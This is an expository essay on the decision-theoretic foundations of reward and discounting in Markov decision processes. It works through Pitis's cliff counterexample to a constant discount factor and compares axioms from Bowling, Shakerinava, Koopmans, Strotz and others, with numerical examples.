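The order of the steps can matter. If a ferry journey comes first and a train journey second, the total is 3 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9u) = 3.5 + 0.45u, where u is the utility of what follows. In the opposite order, it is 3.7 + 0.45u.

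The size of R depends on where we put the zero of the utility scale, so R does not simply measure the pleasure of the journey itself. If we subtract 10 from every utility, all preferences stay the same. The dull and splendid stays are now worth −10 and 0 on arrival, −7 and −2 by ferry, and −9 and 0 by train. The slopes are still 0.5 and 0.9, but the reward is now −2 for the ferry and 0 for the train, so the train now has the higher reward. Moving the zero changes each reward by an amount proportional to 1 − Γ, which differs between actions when their multipliers differ. A comparison of rewards therefore partly reflects the choice of zero, while the multipliers depend only on the preferences.

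### A shorter route through finite histories

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, reach a very similar formula by adding a single axiom to the expected-utility axioms. They consider lotteries over finite trajectories made up of transitions, where a transition t consists of a state, an action and the next state. The added axiom is memorylessness, which the lexicographic theorem also uses. It requires that putting the same trajectory in front of two lotteries that start where it ends does not change the preference between them.

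The proof again relies on the uniqueness of expected utility. Because the order stays the same, putting a transition t in front of a trajectory τ must change its utility by a positive affine function:

u(t followed by τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ), with u = 0 for the empty trajectory.

The reward r and the multiplier m of each transition thus determine the utility of every trajectory, so trajectories don't need to be assigned utilities separately. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call a process with such rewards and multipliers an affine-reward MDP. The empty trajectory is the natural zero of the utility scale, so the rewards are unique up to a positive factor. The multipliers are unique except where all possible continuations are equally good.

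Abel and colleagues proposed a task in which an agent should take different actions in two states, but either action can go with either state. Memorylessness excludes this task because the best action in the second state depends on the action taken in the first, even though the agent reaches the same second state either way. Bowling and colleagues attribute the exclusion to their own axiom, temporal γ-indifference, but memorylessness is enough.

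Memorylessness also allows some surprising preferences. Suppose a good and a poor first leg lead to the same place, where the agent can choose a good or a poor second leg. By itself, the good second leg is worth 10 and the poor one is worth 5. The good first leg has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.1, and the poor one has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1. Two good legs are worth 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 and two poor legs are worth 1 + 1 × 5 = 6, so the agent prefers the two poor legs.

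Bowling and colleagues prove a theorem that connects memorylessness with their own axiom, and they let the multiplier be zero or more. Zero should be possible only where all continuations are equally good, because a zero multiplier makes the agent indifferent between all continuations after the transition. If the agent preferred one of them beforehand, that indifference would violate memorylessness.

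Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe their theorem as equivalent to Pitis's, and point out that he needs two axioms and the assumption of Markov preference, while they need one axiom. But the results differ in one respect, because the multiplier in an affine-reward MDP may depend on the next state, whereas Pitis's Γ(s, a) does not.

Suppose an action leads to sun or rain with equal probability, and the multiplier is 1 after sun and 0.5 after rain. Plan A is worth 10 in the sun and 0 in the rain, while plan B is worth 0 in the sun and 12 in the rain. After the action, but before anyone sees the weather, B is better because its expected value is 6 and A's is 5. Before the action, A is better because it contributes 0.5 × 1 × 10 = 5 and B contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 12 = 3. Memorylessness allows this reversal because it compares futures only from one known next state. Pitis's condition, dynamic consistency,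 is stricter here because it rules the reversal out.

### When the coin falls

Pitis's derivation depends on treating a coin that the agent tosses as an outside lottery, which also makes the timing of the toss irrelevant. Suppose a fair toss decides whether the ferry passenger has a dull or a splendid stay. If the toss happens before departure, the prospect is worth the average of 3 and 8, or 5.5. If it happens on arrival, it is worth 5 then, and the straight line again gives a value before departure of 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5.

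A passenger who dislikes suspense might value the late toss at only 5. For continuations worth 0, 5 and 10 on arrival, the utilities before departure are then 3, 5 and 8. The order is the same, but the utilities before departure do not lie on a straight line when plotted against those on arrival, so no single reward and multiplier can give all three.

In 1978, the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus developed a theory of preferences about when uncertainty resolves. They compared "temporal lotteries", which are probability trees that record when each uncertainty resolves. In *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (1979), they extended the theory to strategies in decision problems with a finite horizon. Pitis likens his prospects to temporal lotteries because both leave all chance unresolved. He describes his Theorem 3 as similar to one of Kreps and Porteus's results, but with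 an affine formula.

*Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (2023) uses a common version of their model with a utility u for current consumption c, a discount factor β and an increasing function φ for attitudes to risk:

Vₜ = u(c) + β × φ⁻¹(E[φ(Vₜ₊₁)]).

Let φ(x) = √x, u(c) = 9 and β = 0.8, and suppose a fair coin makes the future worth 0 or 20. If the coin is tossed next period, the future is worth the square of the average of √0 and √20, which is 5, and the total is 9 + 0.8 × 5 = 13. If the coin is tossed before the current period, the person faces a total of 9 or 25. The average of √9 and √25 is 4, so the lottery is worth 4² = 16. The person values the same odds more when they learn the result early, even though they can't act on it.

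Indifference to timing is a substantial restriction. According to *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021), Kreps–Porteus preferences that ignore the past are indifferent to timing if and only if they reduce to expected utility. A designer has little reason to give a warehouse robot preferences about when uncertainty resolves, so the restriction does no harm there. It matters more in a model of human preferences, since people may care when they learn an exam result or a diagnosis. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh impose the same restriction by defining preferences over lotteries on complete trajectories, which do not record when each uncertainty resolves.

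Randomised policies became an issue again in 2026, when Pitis narrowed the axioms to deterministic policies so that an agent could value its own freedom to choose. The 2019 proof used randomised policies to show that the two utilities agree on lotteries as well as on single plans. Pitis writes that this proof "applies unchanged" in the narrower setting, but the 2026 version of dynamic consistency compares only deterministic plans.

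The suspense-averse passenger illustrates the gap in the derivation. Suppose three deterministic plans have utilities 0, 5 and 10 after an action, and 3, 5 and 8 before it. The order is the same both times, and the four expected-utility axioms allow any assignment of utilities to plans, but no affine function maps the later utilities to the earlier ones. We can repair the derivation by also requiring dynamic consistency for outside lotteries over plans. After the action, a fair toss between the worst and the best plan is as good as the middle plan, but before the action it is better, with an expected utility of 5.5 rather than 5. The stronger axiom rules out this change in preference. It leaves the value of the agent's own choices open, as the 2026 paper intends, but it assumes that the agent is indifferent to the timing of outside lotteries.

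### Comparing prospects from different starting states

The average E[U(s′, Π)] adds up utilities from different states, which makes sense only if those utilities share a scale. An agent never chooses between starting states, so Pitis relies on a hypothetical chooser behind a veil of ignorance. To set up this choice, the 2023 paper places an imaginary state before two starting states and compares the prospects from there. Markov preference then lets us drop the imaginary state from the history. If preferences depend on history, we can't drop it, and Pitis concludes that there is no reason to treat differences in utility between starting states as meaningful, or even to consider lotteries over those states.

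Without a shared scale, we could rescale the utilities from each state separately. Suppose we halve all utilities on arrival in the city but leave those before departure unchanged. The dull and splendid stays are now worth 0 and 5 on arrival, so the ferry's multiplier rises from 0.5 to 1 and the train's from 0.9 to 1.8. If an action has several possible next states, rescaling their utilities differently gives a separate multiplier for each, as in an affine-reward MDP. The size of a multiplier between two different states therefore depends on the hypothetical comparison.

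Some facts about multipliers hold under any rescaling. The ferry and the train leave from the same place and arrive in the same city, so rescaling changes both multipliers by the same factor, and their ratio remains 5 to 9. The multiplier of an action that always returns to its starting state does not change, because the same scale applies before and after the action. In both cases, comparisons between prospects from a single state are enough to show that two actions discount the future differently.

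## Can one constant discount factor reproduce every such preference?

Theorem 3 lets every action have its own multiplier, but it doesn't show that the multipliers ever have to differ. Pitis's cliff example shows that they sometimes do, because no choice of rewards can reproduce its preferences with a single γ.

### The walk along the cliff

A walker follows the side of a cliff in one direction forever, on one of three parallel paths (low, middle or high). At each step the walker either stays on the current path or steps down to the next one. The state is the path the walker is on. Pitis assigns a utility of 100 to staying on the low path forever and the following utilities to plans that start higher up.

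| Plan | Starting in the middle | Starting at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the same path forever | 0 | 50 |
| Walk down to the low path at once | 80 | 70 |
| Wait one step, then walk down | 70 | 60 |

The low path is the best place to be, so the best plan is always to get there without delay, which takes one step from the middle path and two from the high path. A walker who will never move is better off on the high path than on the middle one, but a walker who is about to go down is better off on the middle path because it is closer. These preferences make sense, just as someone might rather live in the country than in the suburbs but rather start a trip to the city from the suburbs.

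Pitis gives the following rewards and multipliers, which reproduce all seven utilities.

| Action | R | Γ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay low | 10 | 0.9 |
| Step down from the middle | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay in the middle | 0 | 0.875 |
| Step down from the top | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay high | 25 | 0.5 |

For example, stepping down from the middle is worth −10 + 0.9 × 100 = 80, and stepping down from the top is worth −2 + 0.9 × 80 = 70. Waiting one step before stepping down is worth 0 + 0.875 × 80 = 70 in the middle and 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 at the top. The value x of staying at the top forever satisfies x = 25 + 0.5x, so x = 50.

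Pitis notes that other tables would also work. Only the rows for staying low and stepping down can vary, because the seven utilities include just one continuation for each of those actions. For example, stepping down from the middle could have a reward of 30 and a multiplier of 0.5, since 30 + 0.5 × 100 is also 80. The rows for staying high and staying in the middle are fixed, because the utilities include two continuations for each, and two points determine a straight line.

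The table also shows that the preferences satisfy all seven axioms. The four expected-utility axioms hold because we value each lottery at the average of its prospects' utilities. Dynamic consistency holds because multiplying utilities by a positive number and adding a constant never changes their order. Policies that generate the same process collect the same rewards and multipliers, so they have the same utility. Horizon continuity holds because every multiplier is below 1. If a walker at the top waits longer and longer before going down, the utility falls from 70 to 60, 55 and 52.5, and approaches 50, the utility of staying forever. For a walker in the middle, it falls from 80 to 70, 61.25 and about 53.6, and approaches 0.

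A walker who doesn't discount rewards could have exactly these utilities. Suppose the walker believes that the walk may end after any step, with a chance of one half after a step along the high path, one eighth after a step along the middle path, and one tenth after any other step. The utilities are then the sums of the expected rewards until the walk ends.

### Why every γ fails

Now suppose we want an MDP with the same three states and a constant γ. We start by making it agree with the true utilities of the four plans that end on the low path. Waiting one step in the middle and then walking down is worth 70, and walking down at once is worth 80, so the reward for staying in the middle must satisfy

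70 = R(stay in the middle) + 80γ, which gives R(stay in the middle) = 70 − 80γ.

In the same way, the utilities at the top require

60 = R(stay high) + 70γ, which gives R(stay high) = 60 − 70γ.

The first of these rewards exceeds the second by 10 − 10γ. Collecting a reward forever multiplies it by 1/(1 − γ), so for every γ below 1, staying in the middle forever is worth exactly 10 more in the MDP than staying high forever, although its true value is 50 lower.

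| γ | Stay in the middle forever | Stay high forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.875 | 0 | −10 |
| 0.9 | −20 | −30 |
| 0.99 | −920 | −930 |
| True utility | 0 | 50 |

The pattern arises because no constant γ can match the value lost by waiting forever at both the top and the middle. Waiting one step lowers the value by 10 in both places. With a constant γ, the next step lowers it by another 10γ, the one after that by 10γ², and so on, so waiting forever lowers it by 10/(1 − γ) in either place. The true drop from never going down is 20 at the top, from 70 to 50, and 80 in the middle, from 80 to 0. Matching these drops requires a γ of 0.5 at the top and 0.875 in the middle.

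### Why rescaling doesn't help

Utilities are only fixed up to a positive affine transformation, so we should check whether a different scale could make the two discounts agree. Take three plans that start at the top. Staying is worth 50, waiting one step and then walking down is worth 60, and walking down at once is worth 70. The multiplier for staying high is the difference that remains between walking down and staying after we put one step of waiting in front of both, divided by the original difference:

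Γ(stay high) = (60 − 50)/(70 − 50) = 10/20 = 0.5.

For the middle path, the same calculation gives

Γ(stay in the middle) = (70 − 0)/(80 − 0) = 70/80 = 0.875.

Rescaling the utilities doesn't change either ratio, even if we use a different scale for each path, because each ratio uses only utilities of prospects that start on the same path. In an MDP with a constant discount, both ratios would have to equal γ.

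We can also read the ratios as break-even probabilities. At the top, the walker is indifferent between waiting one step before walking down and a fair coin toss between walking down at once and staying forever. In the middle, the walker accepts the corresponding gamble only if the chance of walking down at once is at least seven in eight. A constant discount factor requires the break-even probability to be the same in both places.

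### Choices from a single starting point

The failure also appears without any lotteries, in a plain ranking of plans that all start at the top. This matters because one might object that staying high forever and staying in the middle forever start in different states, so nobody ever has to choose between them and ranking them wrongly would never affect what the walker does. The betting odds partly answer this objection, since each gamble involves prospects from one state only.

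A walker at the top can step down once and then stay in the middle forever. By Pitis's table, this plan is worth −2 + 0.9 × 0 = −2, less than the 50 for staying high. The MDP that matches the four descending plans at γ = 0.9 values the plan at −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20, which is more than the −30 it assigns to staying high. The MDP therefore misranks two plans that the walker can choose between. The difference between the MDP's values for these two plans is again 10 for every γ.

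Someone could object that we chose the wrong plans to match. If we don't match the plans that involve waiting, we can set the reward for staying high to 5 and the reward for staying in the middle to 0, while keeping the other rewards and γ = 0.9. The table compares the two MDPs.

| Plan from the top | True utility | MDP that matches the four descending plans | MDP with rewards of 5 and 0 for staying |
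|---|---|---|---|
| Down, down | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Down, wait, down | 61 | 61 | 62.8 |
| Wait, down, down | 60 | 60 | 68 |
| Stay high forever | 50 | −30 | 50 |
| Down, then stay in the middle forever | −2 | −20 | −2 |

The new MDP values both permanent plans correctly, but it ranks "wait, down, down" above "down, wait, down", which reverses the correct order.

Every MDP with these states and a constant discount makes one of these two mistakes. To see why, let h be the reward for staying high, m the reward for staying in the middle and d the reward for stepping down from the top. The plans "down, wait, down" and "wait, down, down" both bring the walker to the middle path after two steps, and they are identical from then on. The difference in their values is therefore

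(d + γm) − (h + γd) = (1 − γ)d + γm − h.

Stepping down and then staying in the middle forever is worth d + γm/(1 − γ), and staying high forever is worth h/(1 − γ). The difference between these two values is

[(1 − γ)d + γm − h]/(1 − γ).

The numerator is the same expression as before, and 1 − γ is positive. So if an MDP ranks "down, wait, down" above "wait, down, down", it must also rank moving to the middle for good above staying high for good. The walker prefers "down, wait, down" to "wait, down, down", by 61 to 60, but prefers staying high for good to moving to the middle for good, by 50 to −2. No choice of rewards and constant γ can reproduce both preferences, even if only the order of the plans has to match.

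The 61 and the −2 depend on the multiplier of 0.9 for stepping down from the top. Pitis's seven utilities don't determine this multiplier, but any value between 0.25 and 1 leads to the same contradiction. For other values we need lotteries again. Adding a step down before every plan for the middle path doesn't change the break-even chance of seven in eight, so the preferences of a walker at the top would still imply two different discounts.

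The contradiction depends on which policies we compare. "Wait, down, down" requires the walker to stay on the top path at one step and go down from it at the next, so the walker needs some memory or a count of the steps. If we consider only policies that always take the same action on the same path, there are six prospects with different courses: one from the low path, two from the middle and three from the top. The MDP with rewards of 5 and 0 for staying gives all six their true utilities. The cliff example is therefore a counterexample for the wide class of policies in Pitis's framework, but not for this narrower class.

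### What the example refutes

In the opposite direction, Pitis's Theorem 5 shows that the preferences of an MDP with a constant discount satisfy all seven axioms. The first six hold for the same reasons as in the cliff example, and horizon continuity holds because rewards are bounded. If no reward exceeds 10 in absolute value and γ is 0.9, the rewards after the first fifty steps contribute at most 0.9⁵⁰ × 100, or about 0.5, and this bound shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. The theorem also covers tasks that end, with γ = 1.

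The usual definition of an MDP allows γ = 0, but this can violate dynamic consistency, so the theorem requires γ > 0.

Constant discounting is thus a coherent way to value the future, and the cliff example doesn't show otherwise. Pitis observes that the axioms would justify the MDP as the default model of rational preference if they also implied a constant discount, but the example shows that they don't imply one. Bowling and colleagues draw the same lesson from his paper and let the discount vary from step to step in their definition of reward maximisation. Their theorem that rewards can express every goal satisfying their axioms therefore doesn't conflict with the cliff example. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh likewise conclude that rewards may need a separate multiplier.

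The example refutes the claim that, for every process and every preference satisfying the seven axioms, some Markov reward on the given states, with the given transitions and a constant γ, ranks all policies correctly. Each of these conditions matters. Without the Markov condition, for example, the designer could discount the rewards before giving them to the agent, a method from Bowling and colleagues. The walker would receive 25 for the first step along the high path, 12.5 for the second, 6.25 for the third and so on, and these rewards add up to 50 with no further discounting. But the reward for the same action on the same path would then depend on what the walker had done before. Similarly, a designer who took the story about the walk ending literally could write the endings into the transitions, but that would change the process. The example also doesn't rule out enlarging the states.

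Abel and colleagues found sets and orders of policies that no Markov reward can express, but for a different reason. Their tasks compare only deterministic policies that take the same action whenever a state recurs, so a Markov reward could express the cliff preferences if they were restricted to such policies. They also prove that some tasks cannot be expressed even when the designer chooses γ along with the rewards. One of their tasks, taking different actions in two states, violates memorylessness, so even a discount that varied by action would not make it expressible. The cliff preferences violate none of Pitis's axioms, and a variable discount represents them exactly.

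The example also does not depend on a careful choice of numbers. If we keep the other six utilities and change only the value of waiting one step at the top before walking down, the axioms allow any value strictly between 50 and 70. Dynamic consistency requires it to be above 50, because walking down is better than staying. Horizon continuity requires it to be below 70, because otherwise the effect of a later descent would never fade as the walker waited longer. A constant discount factor requires exactly 67.5, the value at which the multiplier for staying high would also be 0.875.

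## Which further axiom would force the discount to be constant?

Pitis's seven axioms let every action have its own multiplier, so an axiom that forces the discount to be constant must restrict the size of the multipliers. A multiplier compares the strength of a preference before a step with its strength after it. Bowling and colleagues express this comparison as an indifference between two lotteries, without mentioning utility. Their axiom allows a different multiplier for each step, but a small change to its wording rules that out.

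### Temporal γ-indifference

Let A and B be lotteries over finite histories, let t be a single step, and let t·A be the lottery that puts t in front of every history in A. We want to express that the preference for t·A over t·B is γ times as strong as the preference for A over B. In utilities, this is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ[u(A) − u(B)].

Moving the negative terms to the other side gives u(t·A) + γu(B) = u(t·B) + γu(A). If we divide both sides by 1 + γ, the weights add up to 1 and we can read them as probabilities. Each side is then the expected utility of a lottery, which gives the axiom of temporal γ-indifference:

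[1/(1 + γ)](t·A) + [γ/(1 + γ)]B ~ [1/(1 + γ)](t·B) + [γ/(1 + γ)]A.

The sign ~ means the person is indifferent. The number γ may depend on the step t and must lie between 0 and 1.

The axiom is easiest to interpret when γ = 1, because both lotteries are then fair coin tosses between A and B. The step t delays A in one lottery and B in the other, and the person must not care which one it delays, even if they like A far more than B. With γ below 1, they would rather delay the worse history when the odds are even, and odds of 1 to γ exactly offset this preference.

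Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy this axiom and the four expected-utility axioms if and only if they have an expected utility function u with

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where h is any history and the empty history has utility 0. The proof is short. The four axioms provide u, and we can shift it so that the empty history gets 0. Let r(t) be the utility of the step t by itself. If we take h for A and the empty history for B, the axiom gives u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), which is the formula. Conversely, if the formula holds, then r(t) cancels when we subtract u(t·B) from u(t·A), and what remains is γ(t) times the original difference.

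This axiom adds little to memorylessness, which already gives each step a positive multiplier. It mainly adds an upper limit of 1, so putting a step in front of two futures can never strengthen the preference between them.

### The same γ for every step

Shakerinava and colleagues obtain a constant discount because their version of the axiom requires a single number γ to balance the two lotteries for every step. They prove that preferences satisfy this axiom, completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if the utility has the form u(e followed by τ) = r(e) + γu(τ), with the same γ for every event e. Adding continuity makes u and r single numbers, as in an ordinary MDP, instead of vectors.

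The cliff example fails this stronger axiom, as we can see by applying the axiom to prospects instead of histories. Let A be walking down at once, B be staying on the same path forever, and t be one step of staying. At the top, A is worth 70, B is worth 50, and waiting before A is worth 60. Waiting before B is the same as B, so it is also worth 50. In the middle, A is worth 80, waiting before A is worth 70, and B is worth 0 with or without the wait.

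| Step t | γ | Odds | Lottery between t·A and B | Lottery between t·B and A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay high | 1/2 | 2 to 1 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| Stay in the middle | 1/2 | 2 to 1 | 46.7 | 26.7 |
| Stay high | 7/8 | 8 to 7 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Stay in the middle | 7/8 | 8 to 7 | 37.3 | 37.3 |

The lotteries balance at odds of 2 to 1 at the top but 8 to 7 in the middle. The walker's preferences therefore satisfy the axiom if γ can vary with the step, but violate it if γ must be constant.

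A constant γ also rules out the earlier preference for two poor legs of a journey over two good ones. If γ is 0.9 for both first legs, the good legs are worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 and the poor ones 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5.

Even familiar tasks may not have a strictly constant discount. Bowling and colleagues point out that in tasks that end, the discount is often a constant below 1 until the last step, then 0 at termination. Pitis instead uses a terminal state that repeats forever, which keeps the discount constant if that state gives zero reward.

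The choice of γ is part of what a reward function means. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to words, since rewards express a preference only once we have settled how they combine. They regard the axioms of Bowling and colleagues as one of many ways to connect rewards to preferences, most of them still unexplored.

### Additivity and a discount of 1

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh propose an axiom called additivity, which fixes the multiplier at exactly 1. Let L and M be lotteries over trajectories that start in the same state, let N and K be any two lotteries, and let τ₁ and τ₂ be trajectories that end in that state. The axiom requires that

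p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N is at least as good as p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

if and only if the same holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁. Memorylessness covers only the case in which N and K are the same. Additivity also lets them differ, so it constrains how much the choice between L and M matters compared with the choice between N and K.

To see why the multiplier must be 1, take a fair toss between a trajectory τ and the empty trajectory. Writing the two results in the opposite order gives the same lottery, so the person is indifferent between the two versions. Now put a step t in front of the first result in each version. By additivity, the person is still indifferent, so

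½[r(t) + m(t)u(τ)] + ½ × 0 = ½r(t) + ½u(τ).

This simplifies to m(t)u(τ) = u(τ), so m(t) must be 1 unless u(τ) is 0. If every possible continuation has utility 0, the multiplier makes no difference and we can also set it to 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the four expected-utility axioms, additivity is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference with γ = 1 throughout.

Additivity excludes ordinary impatience. Suppose a person with γ = 0.9 faces a fair toss between a prize worth 10 and nothing, and waiting one step earns nothing. If the prize is delayed by one step, the toss is worth 4.5. If the "nothing" is delayed instead, the toss is worth 5. Additivity requires the person to be indifferent between these two lotteries. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh can still accommodate discounting by including in the transitions a chance that the process ends.

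### Koopmans and streams without risk

Economists had derived a constant discount factor long before, from preferences that involve no lotteries. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), the economist Tjalling Koopmans considered endless programmes of consumption, with one bundle of goods for each period. His first five postulates require:

- a continuous utility function;
- that changing the first period's consumption can make a difference;
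- that the ranking of first-period bundles does not depend on what follows, and the ranking of what follows does not depend on the first bundle;
- that moving two programmes one period later, behind the same first bundle, does not change their order, a condition called stationarity;
- that a best and a worst programme exist.

These postulates give only a recursive form, U(x₁, x₂, …) = V(u(x₁), U(x₂, x₃, …)), in which V is increasing in both arguments. V does not have to be a sum, and the weight on the future can depend on present consumption.

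Suppose a year can be frugal, normal or lavish, with rewards of 0, 2 and 4 and multipliers of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. The utility of a programme is the first year's reward plus that year's multiplier times the utility of the rest. Utilities range from 0 for a life of frugal years to 8 for a life of lavish ones. Over this range, a lavish first year is always better than a normal one, and a normal one better than a frugal one, so the ranking of first years does not depend on what follows. The multipliers are positive, so stationarity holds too.

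Koopmans obtained a constant factor by adding another independence postulate, under which the ranking of outcomes in the first two periods does not depend on what follows them. The example violates this postulate. A lavish year and then a frugal year are worth 4 + 0.4u, where u is the utility of everything afterwards, while two normal years are worth 3.4 + 0.49u. The lavish year and then the frugal year are better if a frugal life follows (u = 0), by 4 to 3.4, but the two normal years are better if a lavish life follows (u = 8), by 7.32 to 7.2.

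Together with stationarity, the added postulate lets us write the utility as a sum, u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + u₃(x₃) + …. Stationarity then requires the sum u₂(x₁) + u₃(x₂) + … to rank all programmes the same way as the first sum. Such a sum is unique up to a common positive factor and added constants. So, apart from constants, u₂ must be some α times u₁, u₃ must be α times u₂, and so on. The weights are therefore 1, α, α² and so on, with α below 1.

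Pitis's axioms do not include even Koopmans's weaker independence condition, since they let the choice between ferry and train depend on the stay that follows. In Koopmans's setting, unlike in an MDP, any bundle can follow any other. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that many combinations of transitions are impossible in a decision process, so older theorems about additive utility do not apply there directly.

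Some people may not have a single discount factor in mind. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) gives axioms for streams of utility under which a person uses a closed set of discount factors. With one more axiom and a stronger monotonicity condition, the set contains only one factor. In the paper's interpretation, this decision maker is fully confident.

### Does consistency over time require a constant factor?

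The economist Robert Strotz gave the best-known argument that rationality requires a constant discount factor in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). Suppose the weight on a reward depends only on how many steps away it is, and let D(k) be the weight at k steps. A person comparing rewards five and six steps away gives the later one D(6)/D(5) times the weight of the earlier one. Five steps later, the same rewards are zero and one step away, and the ratio is D(1)/D(0). The person is sure to keep to their plan in every such case only if the ratio is the same at every distance, so the weights must be 1, γ, γ², γ³ and so on.

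Hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists use to describe how people and animals choose, fails this test. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) uses the weights 1/(1 + kt) for a reward t steps away. With k = 1, the one-step factor is 1/2 at the start and rises to 10/11 after nine steps. The paper illustrates the effect with a choice between $1 at time t and $1.10 one step later. With k = 1, a person prefers to wait for the $1.10 if the dollar is more than nine steps away but takes the dollar if it is closer, so they plan to wait and then change their mind as the date approaches.

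Strotz's argument applies only if the weights depend on delay alone, and an agent can drop that condition in two ways and remain consistent. One is to let the weights depend on the date. For example, an agent can fix its hyperbolic weights at the start and keep using them. At step 365 it compares weights of 1/366 and 1/367, as it did when it first made its plan, and still waits for the $1.10. It is consistent, but it would have taken the dollar if offered the same choice at step 0. Its preferences depend on the time, which violates Pitis's assumption of Markov preference unless the state includes a clock.

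Moghimi and colleagues build agents of this kind. Fedus and colleagues, in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), had trained agents with hyperbolic discounting but used the same policy at every time step. Moghimi and colleagues let the policy change over time, and report faster learning and higher returns, including on Atari games. These results show that an agent with such a goal needs a clock, but they don't give a reason to adopt the goal.

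The other way is to let the weights depend on what happens, as in Pitis's theorem. Suppose a traveller discounts each day by a factor of 0.99. A one-day train journey then has a multiplier of 0.99, and a seven-day ferry journey has one of 0.99⁷ (about 0.93). A one-day drive on a road where 5 per cent of travellers die has a multiplier of 0.95 × 0.99 (about 0.94). If each journey counts as one step, no constant γ fits all three. Yet the traveller never has a reason to change plans, because each multiplier is positive and applies equally to everything that could follow the journey.

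A defender of constant discounting could reply that this traveller does have a constant discount of 0.99 per day of survival, and that the multipliers vary only because the model treats unequal journeys as equal steps. This is a good reply when duration and danger explain all the variation, and it supports using a constant γ when all steps are equally long and equally safe. But Pitis's axioms and consistency over time also allow the multipliers to vary for other reasons, such as an agent's attitude to risk.

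### Risk

Suppose an agent collects points, and its utility for a total of G points is 1 − 2^(−G). Each further point is worth half as much as the one before, so the agent is averse to risk. One sure point has a utility of 0.5, while a fair toss between no points and two points has an expected utility of only 0.375. If a step pays r points and the rest of the history pays G, then

1 − 2^(−r − G) = [1 − 2^(−r)] + 2^(−r) × [1 − 2^(−G)].

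The agent's utility is the current step's reward plus a multiplier times the utility of the remaining steps. A step that gives one point has a reward of 0.5 and a multiplier of 0.5, while a step that gives two points has a reward of 0.75 and a multiplier of 0.25. The agent satisfies temporal γ-indifference with a γ that varies by step, but no constant γ fits, even if all steps are equally long and safe.

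Without uncertainty, the same agent prefers more points to fewer, just like an agent that adds up points without discounting. The varying multipliers affect only its choices between lotteries. An argument like Koopmans's, which covers only deterministic streams, therefore cannot establish a constant discount when outcomes are uncertain.

In *Discounting Axioms Imply Risk Neutrality* (2013), Sobel found that if a person's preferences among random streams satisfy his axioms for discounting and also have an expected utility function, that function must be affine in the discounted sum of rewards. The person must therefore be neutral towards risk in that sum. They can still be averse to risk in money, since the reward for a period can be, say, the square root of that period's income.

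Some designers want that. They may, for instance, subtract a penalty for variance from the expected total. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses an action that yields 0 or 1. Suppose the penalty is four times the variance. If the agent always chooses 1, the total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so the policy scores 0.5. If it always chooses the opposite of what it first received, the total is always 1 and the policy scores 1. The best action therefore depends on the amount received earlier. Under a Markov reward, there is always a best policy that does not depend on that amount.

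The variance penalty conflicts with temporal γ-indifference. Suppose t is a step that pays 1, A is a history that pays 1 and B is a history that pays 0. At γ = 1, the axiom requires indifference between a fair toss of t·A and B, which gives a total of 2 or 0, and a fair toss of t·B and A, which gives 1 either way. Under the variance penalty, the first scores −3 and the second scores 1. A γ of about 0.06 would make the two lotteries score the same. But if we replace A with a fair toss between 0 and 1, the lottery between t·A and B scores lower than the lottery between t·B and A at every γ from 0 to 1.

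Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to this axiom, but the goal also violates independence. A sure 1 scores higher than a sure 0, but mixing each half and half with a sure 0 reverses the order. The first mixture scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5 and the second scores 0. The agent would turn down a 50% chance to win a point even though it had nothing to lose, which is a good reason to doubt that a variance penalty expresses what the designer wants.

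A more sensible goal can violate only temporal γ-indifference. Suppose the designer wants a total payment close to 1 and assigns utilities of −2, 1 and 0 to totals of 0, 1 and 2. The agent maximises expected utility, so the four expected-utility axioms hold. At the start, a payment of 1 gives 3 more utility than a payment of 0. After a step that has already paid 1, it gives 1 less. The multiplier would have to be −1/3, which the axiom does not allow.

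Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, study which of these goals are compatible with a fixed discount. They let the state record a "stock", which keeps track of past rewards relative to a target. Their condition, "indifference to γ", requires that multiplying all totals by γ never reverses a preference between two distributions of totals. If the goal is to maximise the expected value of some function f of the total, this holds exactly when there is a number α with

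f(γc) = αf(c) + (1 − α)f(0) for every total c,

where α must be positive and, if γ is below 1, also below 1.

An agent that minimises the expected squared distance from a target meets the condition with α = γ². In a task with a fixed end and bounded rewards, its goal is therefore equivalent to an ordinary discounted reward with a constant factor of γ² instead of γ, for example 0.81 instead of 0.9. The agent that collects points fails the condition. It prefers a sure point to a fair toss between zero and four points, by 0.5 to 0.47. If γ = 0.5 and everything arrives one step later, the choice is between half a point and a toss between zero and two points, and the agent prefers the toss, by 0.375 to 0.29. Pires and colleagues prove that no choice of reward can turn a goal that fails the condition into an ordinary discounted sum, even if the state includes the stock.

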